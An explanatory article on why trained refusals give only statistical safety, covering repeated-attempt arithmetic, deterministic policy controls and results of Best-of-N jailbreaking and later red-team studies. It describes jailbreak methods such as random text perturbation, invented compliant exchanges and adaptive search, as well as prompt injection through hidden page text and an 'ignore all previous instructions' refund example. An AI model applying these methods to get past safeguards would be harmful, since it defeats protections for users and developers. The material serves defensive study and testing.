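# When trained behavior is an adequate safeguard for AI systems, and when it is not

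## Average-case safety, worst-case safety and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions, decline to help with crimes or weapons, and ignore commands that strangers have planted in documents the models read. Many models now work as agents that act through tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account, so their mistakes can move money or delete files.

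The further training is a kind of behavior shaping, which means training or instructing a model so that unwanted outputs become unlikely but not impossible. Engineers can also put a rule in the ordinary software around the model, so that a forbidden action fails even when the model attempts it. Behavior shaping is more flexible because it also covers situations nobody wrote a rule for, and it works most of the time. Whether that is reliable enough depends on who supplies the inputs, how many tries they get and how much harm a single failure would do.

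### How training changes a model's outputs

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far. The surrounding software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer is therefore one draw from an enormous set of possible answers, and training changes how likely each one is.

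Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, in which they collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as standard practice. Training on human feedback comes next. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labelers. They then trained another model to give any answer a numerical score, called the reward, and used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher scores. A model optimized too strongly for the score ends up exploiting flaws in the scoring, so for every token they subtracted a penalty that grew as the new model's probabilities moved away from those of the fine-tuned one. Developers use the same methods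 to train refusals, adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples and rewarding refusal more than compliance.

The penalty has a consequence that one can write down. Leaving aside some details of the training recipe, the model that does best under "reward minus penalty" gives answer y to request x with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the earlier model's probability, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the earlier model was equally likely to comply with a harmful request and to refuse it, and that refusing earns 10β more reward. The odds of compliance then fall from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 22,000. The probability of compliance is much lower but still above zero, as it would be for any finite reward. Real training only approximates this optimum, so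 the exact figure may not hold for a real model. But language models generally turn their internal scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never reaches zero.

Developers can configure sampling to discard the least likely tokens or always choose the most likely one. Either setting removes some rare outputs for a given input, but this gives little protection. Changing a few words of the input changes the whole distribution, so an answer with negligible probability under one wording can be the most likely answer under another.

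In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that if developers "train the model to never do X", the guarantee is statistical. It holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and the context. They compare this with the no-execute bit, a hardware flag that stops a processor from running stored data as if it were code. Operating systems can build memory protection on that flag because it works every time. It is hard to see how they could do so if it worked 99% of the time.

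### Where difficult inputs come from

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, meant to turn the agent against its user. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. (Terminology varies. Microsoft (2025), explaining how it defends its own products, calls the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for attacks by the user.)

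In Microsoft's standard example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page. The software combines the page's text with the user's request and passes both to the model as one input. If someone has put instructions on the page, perhaps in white text on a white background, the model may treat them as part of the request. Emails, shared documents and tool results can contain such instructions too. Developers cannot simply train an agent to ignore every instruction it finds because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, an agent learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, which is full of instructions written by other people.

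Some difficult inputs arise by chance, without anyone trying to cause a failure. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of an agent that picks the wrong Mike when a user types "email Mike about the project update". When inputs arise only by chance, a failure that requires one very peculiar sentence will be about as rare as that sentence.

Testers also run each new model against fixed lists of known attacks, which gives them repeatable scores for comparing versions. But developers can train on the same attacks, and a good score then shows mainly that the model handles the attacks on those lists.

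An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense and to earlier failures. Such an attacker needs to find only one bad input, however rare it is in ordinary use. Christodorescu and colleagues give a technical reason to expect this search to go well. Language models compute with continuous quantities, so attackers can use optimization methods to look for inputs that seem harmless but cause a violation. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on when to assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, distinguishes several reasons for that assumption and criticizes people for conflating them. The first reason it lists, that someone is optimizing against you, bears most directly on jailbreaks and prompt injections.

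### Average case and worst case

Average-case safety is a low failure rate on the inputs that developers expect a system to receive. Worst-case safety is the absence of failure on any input within a stated class, including inputs chosen by an opponent. DeepMind (2019) observed that the usual machine learning practice of training on one set of data and testing on another measures average-case performance, and it used "robustness" to mean acceptably high performance even in the worst case. A model that fails on one ordinary request in a million, but fails every time on a particular sentence, has excellent average-case safety even though anyone who knows that sentence can make it fail.

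The definition of worst-case safety needs the words "within a stated class" because nobody can promise good behavior in all respects on all conceivable inputs. Engineers can try to make a narrower claim true, such as "no web page can cause this agent to spend more than $500," which specifies both the inputs and the failure.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, has given a clear reason for treating average-case and worst-case safety separately. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano separately measures the probability that a learning system ever causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns assuming that it does not. If the two were combined into a single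 average, many thousands of smooth trips would outweigh a pedestrian's death.

In Christiano's setup, developers have a judge during training who can look at any record of the system's observations and actions, including invented ones, and say whether it is catastrophic. Once the system is deployed, there is no time to consult the judge. If developers could consult the judge without limit during training, they could in principle solve the problem by searching every possible environment for one in which the system does something catastrophic, training against that case, and repeating until none remained. Christiano argues that this process converges for any competent learner. But the search grows exponentially, so the practical substitute is an adversary, another learning system that searches for bad cases. If the adversary finds none, the developers hope that none exist. Christiano saw serious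 problems with this approach and did not think it could work on its own.

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) deals with the easier half of the problem. It calls a situation low-stakes when no handful of decisions matters much by itself, so that only average behavior over long periods counts. "Long" here means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Under that assumption, nobody has to anticipate the tricky cases. When the inputs change, the model does badly for a while, then adapts as developers train it on the new cases. Its mistakes in the meantime do little harm in total because each decision matters so little.

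There is also a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, let k be the delay (counted in decisions) before a model trained on the latest data is in use, and let T be the total number of decisions. The aim is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved model, of order

ρ · k · √T

Going from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000 multiplies the number of decisions by 100 but this bound only by 10, so the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can empty a bank account, then ρ is the whole account and the bound does not protect its owner. Proofs of this kind of bound also require a convex loss function (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single bottom), which neural networks do not have. Christiano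 offers heuristic reasons for expecting similar behavior from neural networks, and says that the experiments known at the time broadly fit.

Low stakes in this sense do not imply safety, because people can correct an error afterward only if someone can tell that it has occurred. Christiano imagines a world that restricts change so heavily that every change is split into tiny steps over thousands of days, and points out that this world could still deteriorate if people did not understand what the AI systems were doing.

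Daniel Ziegler, a machine-learning researcher, argued on episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that a very intelligent system with real influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions. Retraining would come too late, so the system has to get things right every time, or very close to it. This is less demanding than it may sound, because it concerns only avoiding disaster. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes from Christiano the goal that a model should do well on average and always behave acceptably, with only the second requirement needing a worst-case guarantee.

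How much harm a model's mistake can do depends mostly on how the model is deployed. In Microsoft Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it, so a bad draft is only a brief annoyance. If the same model had permission to send email by itself, it could send a confidential document to a stranger, and later training would not undo the disclosure.

### What repetition does to a small probability

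Call p the per-attempt success probability, the chance that one attempt on one given target succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Even when p is only 1%, an attacker with 90 attempts succeeds at least once about 60% of the time, since 0.99^90 is about 0.40. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 95% at around the 300th.

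| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 59.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

When Np is small, the chance of at least one success is close to Np, so training that makes p ten times smaller means an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. How much this helps depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. A cut from 1% to 0.1% takes someone with ten tries from about a 10% chance to a 1% chance, which may well be enough to make them give up. Someone with 10,000 tries is almost certain to succeed at either rate. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point with an access monitor that correctly denies unauthorized requests 99% of the time and leaves attackers the remaining 1% to exploit.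 With a prompt injection, the attacker may not need to be present, since every visit by an agent to a planted page is another attempt.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. If the software always picks the most likely token, sending the same input again should produce the same output, so attackers gain nothing unless they vary the wording. An attacker who learns from failures raises p over time, which makes the formula's result too low. The value of p also varies considerably between forbidden requests. Researchers have therefore measured how success grows with the number of attempts instead of relying on the formula. The formula is still the right starting point, and it is enough to show that a failure rate means little unless one also knows the number of attempts.

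The same reasoning, run backward, tells testers what they may conclude from a clean record. Suppose a safeguard goes through m independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, a run that clean had probability (1 − p)^m. Find the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so m · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/m. If there are no failures in m trials, the failure rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of endoscopic operations. They described it as a good approximation for more than 30 cases. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings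 of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also rely on it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. That review adds that the rule can suggest a higher frequency for an unobserved side effect than the real one. This happens when people read 3/m as an estimate instead of an upper bound, since the true rate may be far lower.

A safeguard that survives 1,000 trials without a failure may still have a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would produce at least one failure 95% of the time, so a clean test does very little to rule out a successful attack of the same length. To keep the chance of any success in N attempts down to 1%, the failure rate p has to be about 0.01/N. Supporting that figure with clean trials alone takes about 300N trials, or 300,000 if the attacker has 1,000 attempts.

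A failure rate measured in trials applies to later attempts only if both come from the same source. This is often a reasonable assumption for chance failures, because testers can sample ordinary traffic. But adaptive attackers deliberately write inputs unlike anything in the sample, so good behavior on any number of ordinary requests puts no limit on how often they succeed.

### A rule in code

A deterministic control is a rule enforced by ordinary software outside the model, which gives the same result for the same action whatever the model outputs. A payment limit is one example. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A customer with a damaged $149 order tells it to ignore all previous instructions and refund $10,000. The operator could write "Never refund more than the order total"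 into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Saboo and Dong call this a soft constraint, which a prompt injection can bypass and which may behave unpredictably when the operator updates the model.

The operator could also put the limit in code. Whenever the agent proposes a refund, a few lines of software look up the order total and reject the refund if it is larger. Even if an attacker completely deceives the model, a refund above the order total still fails. In the formula above, p is zero for that action, however many times the attacker tries.

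Díaz and colleagues describe the general form, which Google calls a policy engine. It intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. One of their sample policies blocks any purchase over $500 and requires confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. A limit like this also lowers Christiano's ρ, the most damage a single decision can do, and so can move a deployment some way toward the low-stakes setting, where good average behavior from the model is enough.

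The guarantee is only as good as the rule and the code that implements it. In Saboo and Dong's sample code, for example, the check on refunds blocks any update to the table of orders unless the text of the command contains the characters "149.00". The automated tests published with the code confirm that it stops a refund of 10000.00. But it would allow a refund of 9149.00, which contains the same characters, and block a legitimate refund of 80.00 on another order. The code is a demonstration built around a single order, and comparing numbers instead of text would fix the check. Still, a deterministic rule with a gap fails the same way every time, so an attacker who finds the gap needs only one attempt.

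Correct code can also enforce an inadequate rule. If the $500 policy applies only to individual purchases, an agent under an attacker's influence can make a hundred purchases of $99 without asking anyone, so a sensible operator would also limit the total. In other cases, no fixed rule works. Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. Sometimes the user wanted a summary sent and sometimes an attacker is stealing the contents, but the sequence of actions is the same. The researchers conclude that classical software restrictions lack the context a versatile agent needs, and that trained defenses are not enough on their own for critical or irreversible actions, which is why Google uses both.

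Microsoft takes a similar position. It prefers deterministic defenses where possible, but in 2025 it still described deterministic detection of prompt injections as an open research problem. It therefore puts many of its fixed rules at the point where damage would occur. After the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted instructions could leak a user's data through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route regardless of what text the model produced. Some researchers have gone further and designed whole agents around rules enforced in code. These defenses work best when the harm is an action that software can recognize, such as a payment or a request to an outside server. When the harm lies in the meaning of an answer, as with advice on making a poison, no simple numerical check can detect it. Developers then have to rely on the judgment of trained models, which have some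 chance of error on every attempt.

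## Best-of-N jailbreaking: what repeated random variation achieved

A user who gets a refusal can ask again in slightly different words. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works for an attacker who varies the request at random and learns nothing from failed attempts. With enough attempts, the method got harmful answers from every leading model they tested.

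### How the attack works

In best-of-N jailbreaking, a program randomly changes a harmful request while keeping it readable to a person. For text, it shuffles letters inside words, changes capitalization and alters an occasional character. It sends the changed request to the model under attack, and a second model grades the answer as harmful or harmless. If the answer is harmful, the program stops. Otherwise it makes new random changes to the original request and tries again, up to N tries in total.

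The program only needs to send inputs and read replies, so it works on models that companies offer over the internet. It doesn't use earlier replies to improve later tries, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of what repetition can do. The researchers reported the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, which is the share of requests on which at least one of N tries succeeds.

The text experiments in "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing refusals, and allowed up to 10,000 variations of each. The experiments ran Google's Gemini models without an optional safety filter because an attacker would also switch it off.

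Grading is harder when there are so many tries. With 10,000 tries per request, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly report a success on every request, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore made the program ignore very short answers and answers that mostly repeated the request, and they read every answer the grader flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, and they report that most successes were comprehensive.

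Later work confirms that measured success depends heavily on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each without changing a word. Every request had at least one success when the grader only checked for stock refusal phrases. The share fell to half when the grader was a language model that also judged how specific and convincing the answers were.

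Human review can also make an attack look weaker than it is. The program stopped as soon as the grader flagged an answer as harmful. If a reviewer then overruled the grader, the request counted as unbroken, even though later tries might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the success rate on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levels off at high N.

### Results on text, images and speech

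When the researchers made each of 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in plain words, they got a harmful answer to one of them (0.6%). With 100 random variations of each request, the success rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. The rate rose at different speeds on the other models, but it kept rising with the number of variations on all of them.

| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Total cost at 100 tries |
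|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 |

These percentages are shares of requests, not tries. Even after 10,000 tries each, about 35 of the 159 requests had produced nothing harmful from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the requests that eventually produced a harmful response, 53% to 71% did so within the first 100 tries on the Claude and GPT models, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

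An attacker with a small budget can get much of the benefit of Best-of-N jailbreaking. Getting GPT-4o to comply with half of the requests cost about $9, while reaching 89% cost $866. These totals include grading the responses, which accounted for 95% of the cost on the cheapest target models, so a cheaper grader would have lowered the totals considerably.

The researchers also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a training method that diverts a model's internal activity when it is leading toward harmful output. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a similar Llama model without circuit breakers. This is a real improvement, but an attacker would still succeed more often than not.

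Cygnet, a commercial system that adds undisclosed defenses to circuit breakers, did much better at first, with an attack success rate of only 5% after 6,000 tries. When the researchers changed the system prompt as well, the rate rose to 67%. In 90% of the answers the grader flagged, Cygnet had printed a notice that it was cutting the model off, but only after some harmful information had come out.

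Random variation also worked on images and speech. For images, the researchers displayed each request as text in varying fonts, colors, sizes and positions. With up to 7,200 tries, they succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4o, 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% with Claude 3 Opus. Images were consistently less effective than text on the same model. For speech, they varied the speed, pitch and volume of recorded requests and added background sounds. This worked on 59% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% with the version of GPT-4o that powered ChatGPT's voice mode. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add that the attack was similarly effective against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

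### Is it the wording or the repetition?

The program varies each request at random, and the model's answer to it is also partly random. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged. With 500 tries on text, random variation succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition, depending on the model. With images, plain repetition never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

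"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" also tested the attack with the sampling temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the answers because the model always picks the most likely token. Repeating the same prompt then achieved almost nothing on most models, but randomly varying the text prompts remained effective. At 10,000 tries, setting the temperature to zero lowered the success rate of the varied prompts by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, though by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

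Even without variation, repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer if there are enough tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, unchanged, to five small open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run). For each request, they compared the model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74%. On Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automated judge graded the answers, so some may have been wrongly marked harmful, but one refusal from a small model is clearly weak evidence that its other possible answers would be safe.

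Hughes and colleagues then resent each successful prompt 100 times to test its reliability. Overall, the prompts produced another harmful answer only about 20% of the time, with averages of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. They found no meaningful link between particular changes and the content of a request. When they showed the models lists of successful and failed prompts, the models could not identify what set the successful ones apart.

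The attack thus seems to exploit variance more than any single weakness. Blocking the exact prompts that have worked would do little good, because an attacker can keep trying variations and the next successful one will probably look different. But the search does find wordings on which the model is unusually weak, even if nobody can say what they have in common. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a successful text prompt worked again 46% of the time, far more often than a random variation of a request that had taken hundreds of tries to break.

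An attacker can also combine random variation with other methods. In one test, the researchers placed a long series of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before the real request. With this addition, they needed about 28 times fewer tries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach the same success rate as random variation alone. The invented exchanges without random variation succeeded on only 6.3% of requests in a single try.

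### Forecasting long attacks from short ones

Running 10,000 tries on every request is expensive for testers too, so Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from a shorter run. They fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where a and b are constants that they estimated separately for each model. If the curve holds, every tenfold increase in the number of tries multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this quantity (using natural logarithms) was 0.89 at 100 tries and 0.47 at 1,000, a factor of about 0.53. Another tenfold increase should bring it to about 0.25, which corresponds to a success rate of 78%. That is the rate the researchers observed at 10,000 tries.

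In a harder test, the researchers used only the results of the first 1,000 tries to forecast the final success rate, at 10,000 tries for text and up to 7,200 for images and speech. Their forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points (2.5 for speech, 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images). Forecasts tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break, partly because the method treated any request that had not succeeded after 1,000 tries as if it never would. Giving those requests a small chance of success improved the text forecasts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made some of the image forecasts much worse, with overestimates of 26 and 32 points.

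An error of about five points over a tenfold extrapolation is small enough for the forecast to be useful to a developer. It does not justify extrapolating much further, especially since Biroli (2026) finds in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent b drifts as N grows.

### How newer models compare

The models in the original experiment are now old, and simple disguises have become much less effective against the best newer ones. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran the largest comparison, testing three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). An uncensored open-weight model wrote the adaptive and persuasive attacks.

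Franco announced the first version in June under the title *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). It counted an attack as successful when at least two of three judge models agreed. One judge approved 99% to 100% of the apparent successes it reviewed, so its vote provided little information. The revised study adds Fable 5.1 and requires agreement from four of five judges, each from a different company.

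The attacks included six fixed ways to disguise a request, such as encoding the text or wrapping it in a role-play template. Applying all six to every request gave 46,956 attempts per model. Another method rewrote each request once in persuasive terms, for example by appealing to authority, without using the target model's replies. The most successful method was an adaptive tree search, in which an attacking model wrote several versions of a request, read the replies, dropped the weak versions and developed the promising ones.

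| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The fixed disguises produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. The gap between these results and those of the adaptive search suggests that safety training has largely dealt with well-known ways of hiding a request, but that attackers can still succeed by changing how they present it. More than half of the adaptive search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first of at most three steps.

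A low success rate on single tries is weak evidence that the newer models resist Best-of-N, though they may well resist it far better than older ones. Franco tried each fixed disguise only once on each request, whereas Hughes and colleagues drew up to 10,000 random variations. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one plain try had a success rate of 0.6%, but repeated random variation eventually succeeded on 78% of requests.

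Several factors complicate the comparison between the three models. Fable 5 returned no answer to 44% of the persuasive and tree-search attempts, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both, 9.7% and 10.1%. Fable 5's lower overall rate therefore came mostly from empty replies, though these do protect against misuse. Fable 5.1 answered more often than Fable 5 and was much more vulnerable to persuasive attacks, but Franco also used a newer attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference. The judges saw only answers that an automated scorer had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. Franco checked only small samples of the adaptive and persuasive results by hand.

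A test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI more closely resembles Best-of-N, but it randomized the choice of technique instead of the spelling. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes several hundred thousand automated prompts that recombined known jailbreak techniques to seek help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, the test used about 1,500 combinations, some chosen uniformly at random and others weighted by an expert toward techniques likely to work.

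FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It estimated that an attacker using its tools could find one for $58 on Grok 4.5 and for under $300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. These costs can't be compared with the $9 for GPT-4o in 2024, because a universal jailbreak is much harder to find than one harmful answer per request. The differences between models show that developers can make undirected search far more expensive, and that some had not done so by July 2026. FAR.AI deliberately left adaptive attacks out of the test, so an expert who learns from refusals might do better for the same money.

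Repetition also still matters in smaller tests. Promptfoo's *Best-of-N Risk Amplification* reports that random text changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests within 1,000 tries on GPT-4.1 mini, a successor to one of the original targets. In one comparison, random changes did worse than a learned attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th, so comparing single tries would have made the learned attack look more dangerous than random changes.

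Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a similar problem with a defense that asks the model to assess each request before answering it. On one open-weight model, Gemma-2-9B, the defense stopped 99.8% of individual tries with a disguised request, but an attacker with 100 tries per request still succeeded on 12 requests out of 100. That is roughly in line with the 18 or so expected if every try had the same independent 0.2% chance of success. By contrast, the original random spelling changes succeeded on 62% of requests without the defense and on none with it.

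The pattern extends to agents. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, reports that every model failed on more test cases as the testers added repeated runs, although each extra run exposed fewer new failures than the one before.

Conversations also give an attacker repeated chances, and the attacker can react to the model's replies. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.2% of the time with single messages and 11.2% of the time in longer conversations. On GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%.

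Many published scores nevertheless describe a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers dozens of models, gives the chance of breaking a model's safeguards against chemical misuse "within one attempt". In November 2026 this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent 1.4% chance, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to be concentrated on the requests where safeguards are easiest to break. Testers would have to make repeated attempts to find out how much lower.

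## Why the success rate rises as it does, and how far it can be forecast

When Hughes and colleagues averaged over 159 harmful requests in their best-of-N experiments, the probability that every try fails fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in the number of tries cut it by about the same factor. This is much slower than the decline we would see if every try had the same independent chance p of success. The probability that all N tries fail would then be (1 − p)^N, which decays exponentially because every further try multiplies it by the same factor, and an attacker who kept trying one request should get through fairly soon.

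### Easy requests fall first

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both patterns can hold at once. When they plotted the best-of-N data separately for each request, failures fell exponentially on individual requests, and only the average followed a power law. They found the same thing when small language models made thousands of attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to some requests being far harder to break than others, with the hardest ones slowing the fall in the average failure rate.

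A made-up test shows how this works. A third of its requests have a 10% chance of success per try, a third have a 1% chance, and a third have a 0.1% chance. The table gives the share of requests that have produced nothing harmful so far.

| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
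| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Average | 75% | 42% | 12% | under 0.01% |

Each row drops quickly once it starts to fall, but the average declines gradually up to 1,000 tries because harder groups of requests remain unbroken after easier ones have been broken. After N tries, most of the unbroken requests have a chance of about 1/N or less of being broken on each try.

The same reasoning gives the exponent. Let f(p) be the density of requests with chance p. The share still unbroken after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over that density. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so at large N only the part of f near zero matters. If f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) there, then

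share unbroken ≈ ∫ e^(−Np) · C p^(b−1) dp = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this shape.

In the made-up test, the average also falls sharply once requests in the hardest group succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues give the same explanation for an exception in the best-of-N data, where the success rate on Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average's fall.

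Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that tests contain just the right spread of difficulty because designers deliberately pick problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to be interested in results that form a neat pattern. If so, the exponent depends on the list of requests as much as on the model, and a developer can't assume the same exponent will hold for a different list.

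### Forecasting from a hundred tries

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the same idea into a forecasting method, which they call SABER. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero that is a power of p, as the derivation above requires, with α in the role of b. For large N the result is

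ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

A larger α means fewer very hard requests and a faster approach to 100%.

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4, so the average chance per try is α/(α + β), or about 9%. At N = 100, Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so the formula gives 1 − 1.69 × 0.158, or 73%. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, a correction for smaller N, raises this to 74%. The next table compares this spread of chances with a test in which every request has the same 9% chance.

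| Tries per request | Chances spread as Beta(0.4, 4) | Every chance equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

A test with one try per request would give the same score in both cases. When the chances are spread out, about 30% of requests have a chance of success per try below 1%, 12% below 0.1%, and 5% below 0.01%. After each tenfold increase in tries, about 40% of the requests that had not yet succeeded still have not, so reaching a 99% success rate would take roughly 370,000 tries per request.

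To use SABER, a tester makes perhaps 100 tries on every request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The most accurate version then starts from the success rate observed after n tries and extends it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

A simpler method uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate. Like the forecasts of Hughes and colleagues, it therefore treats a request with no observed successes as one that will never succeed. SABER gives such a request a low but unknown chance of success.

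Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two automated graders, for 12 combinations. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. In six of the combinations the true rate was above 97%, which left little room to overshoot. On the other six, the errors average about 2.5 points for SABER and 17 for the simpler method. SABER's largest error was for best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes random changes to the text, on GPT-4.1 mini. It predicted 83%, and the true rate was 89%.

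A tester can also use the formula to estimate how many tries an attack needs. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to estimate how many tries per request it would take to break 95% of requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

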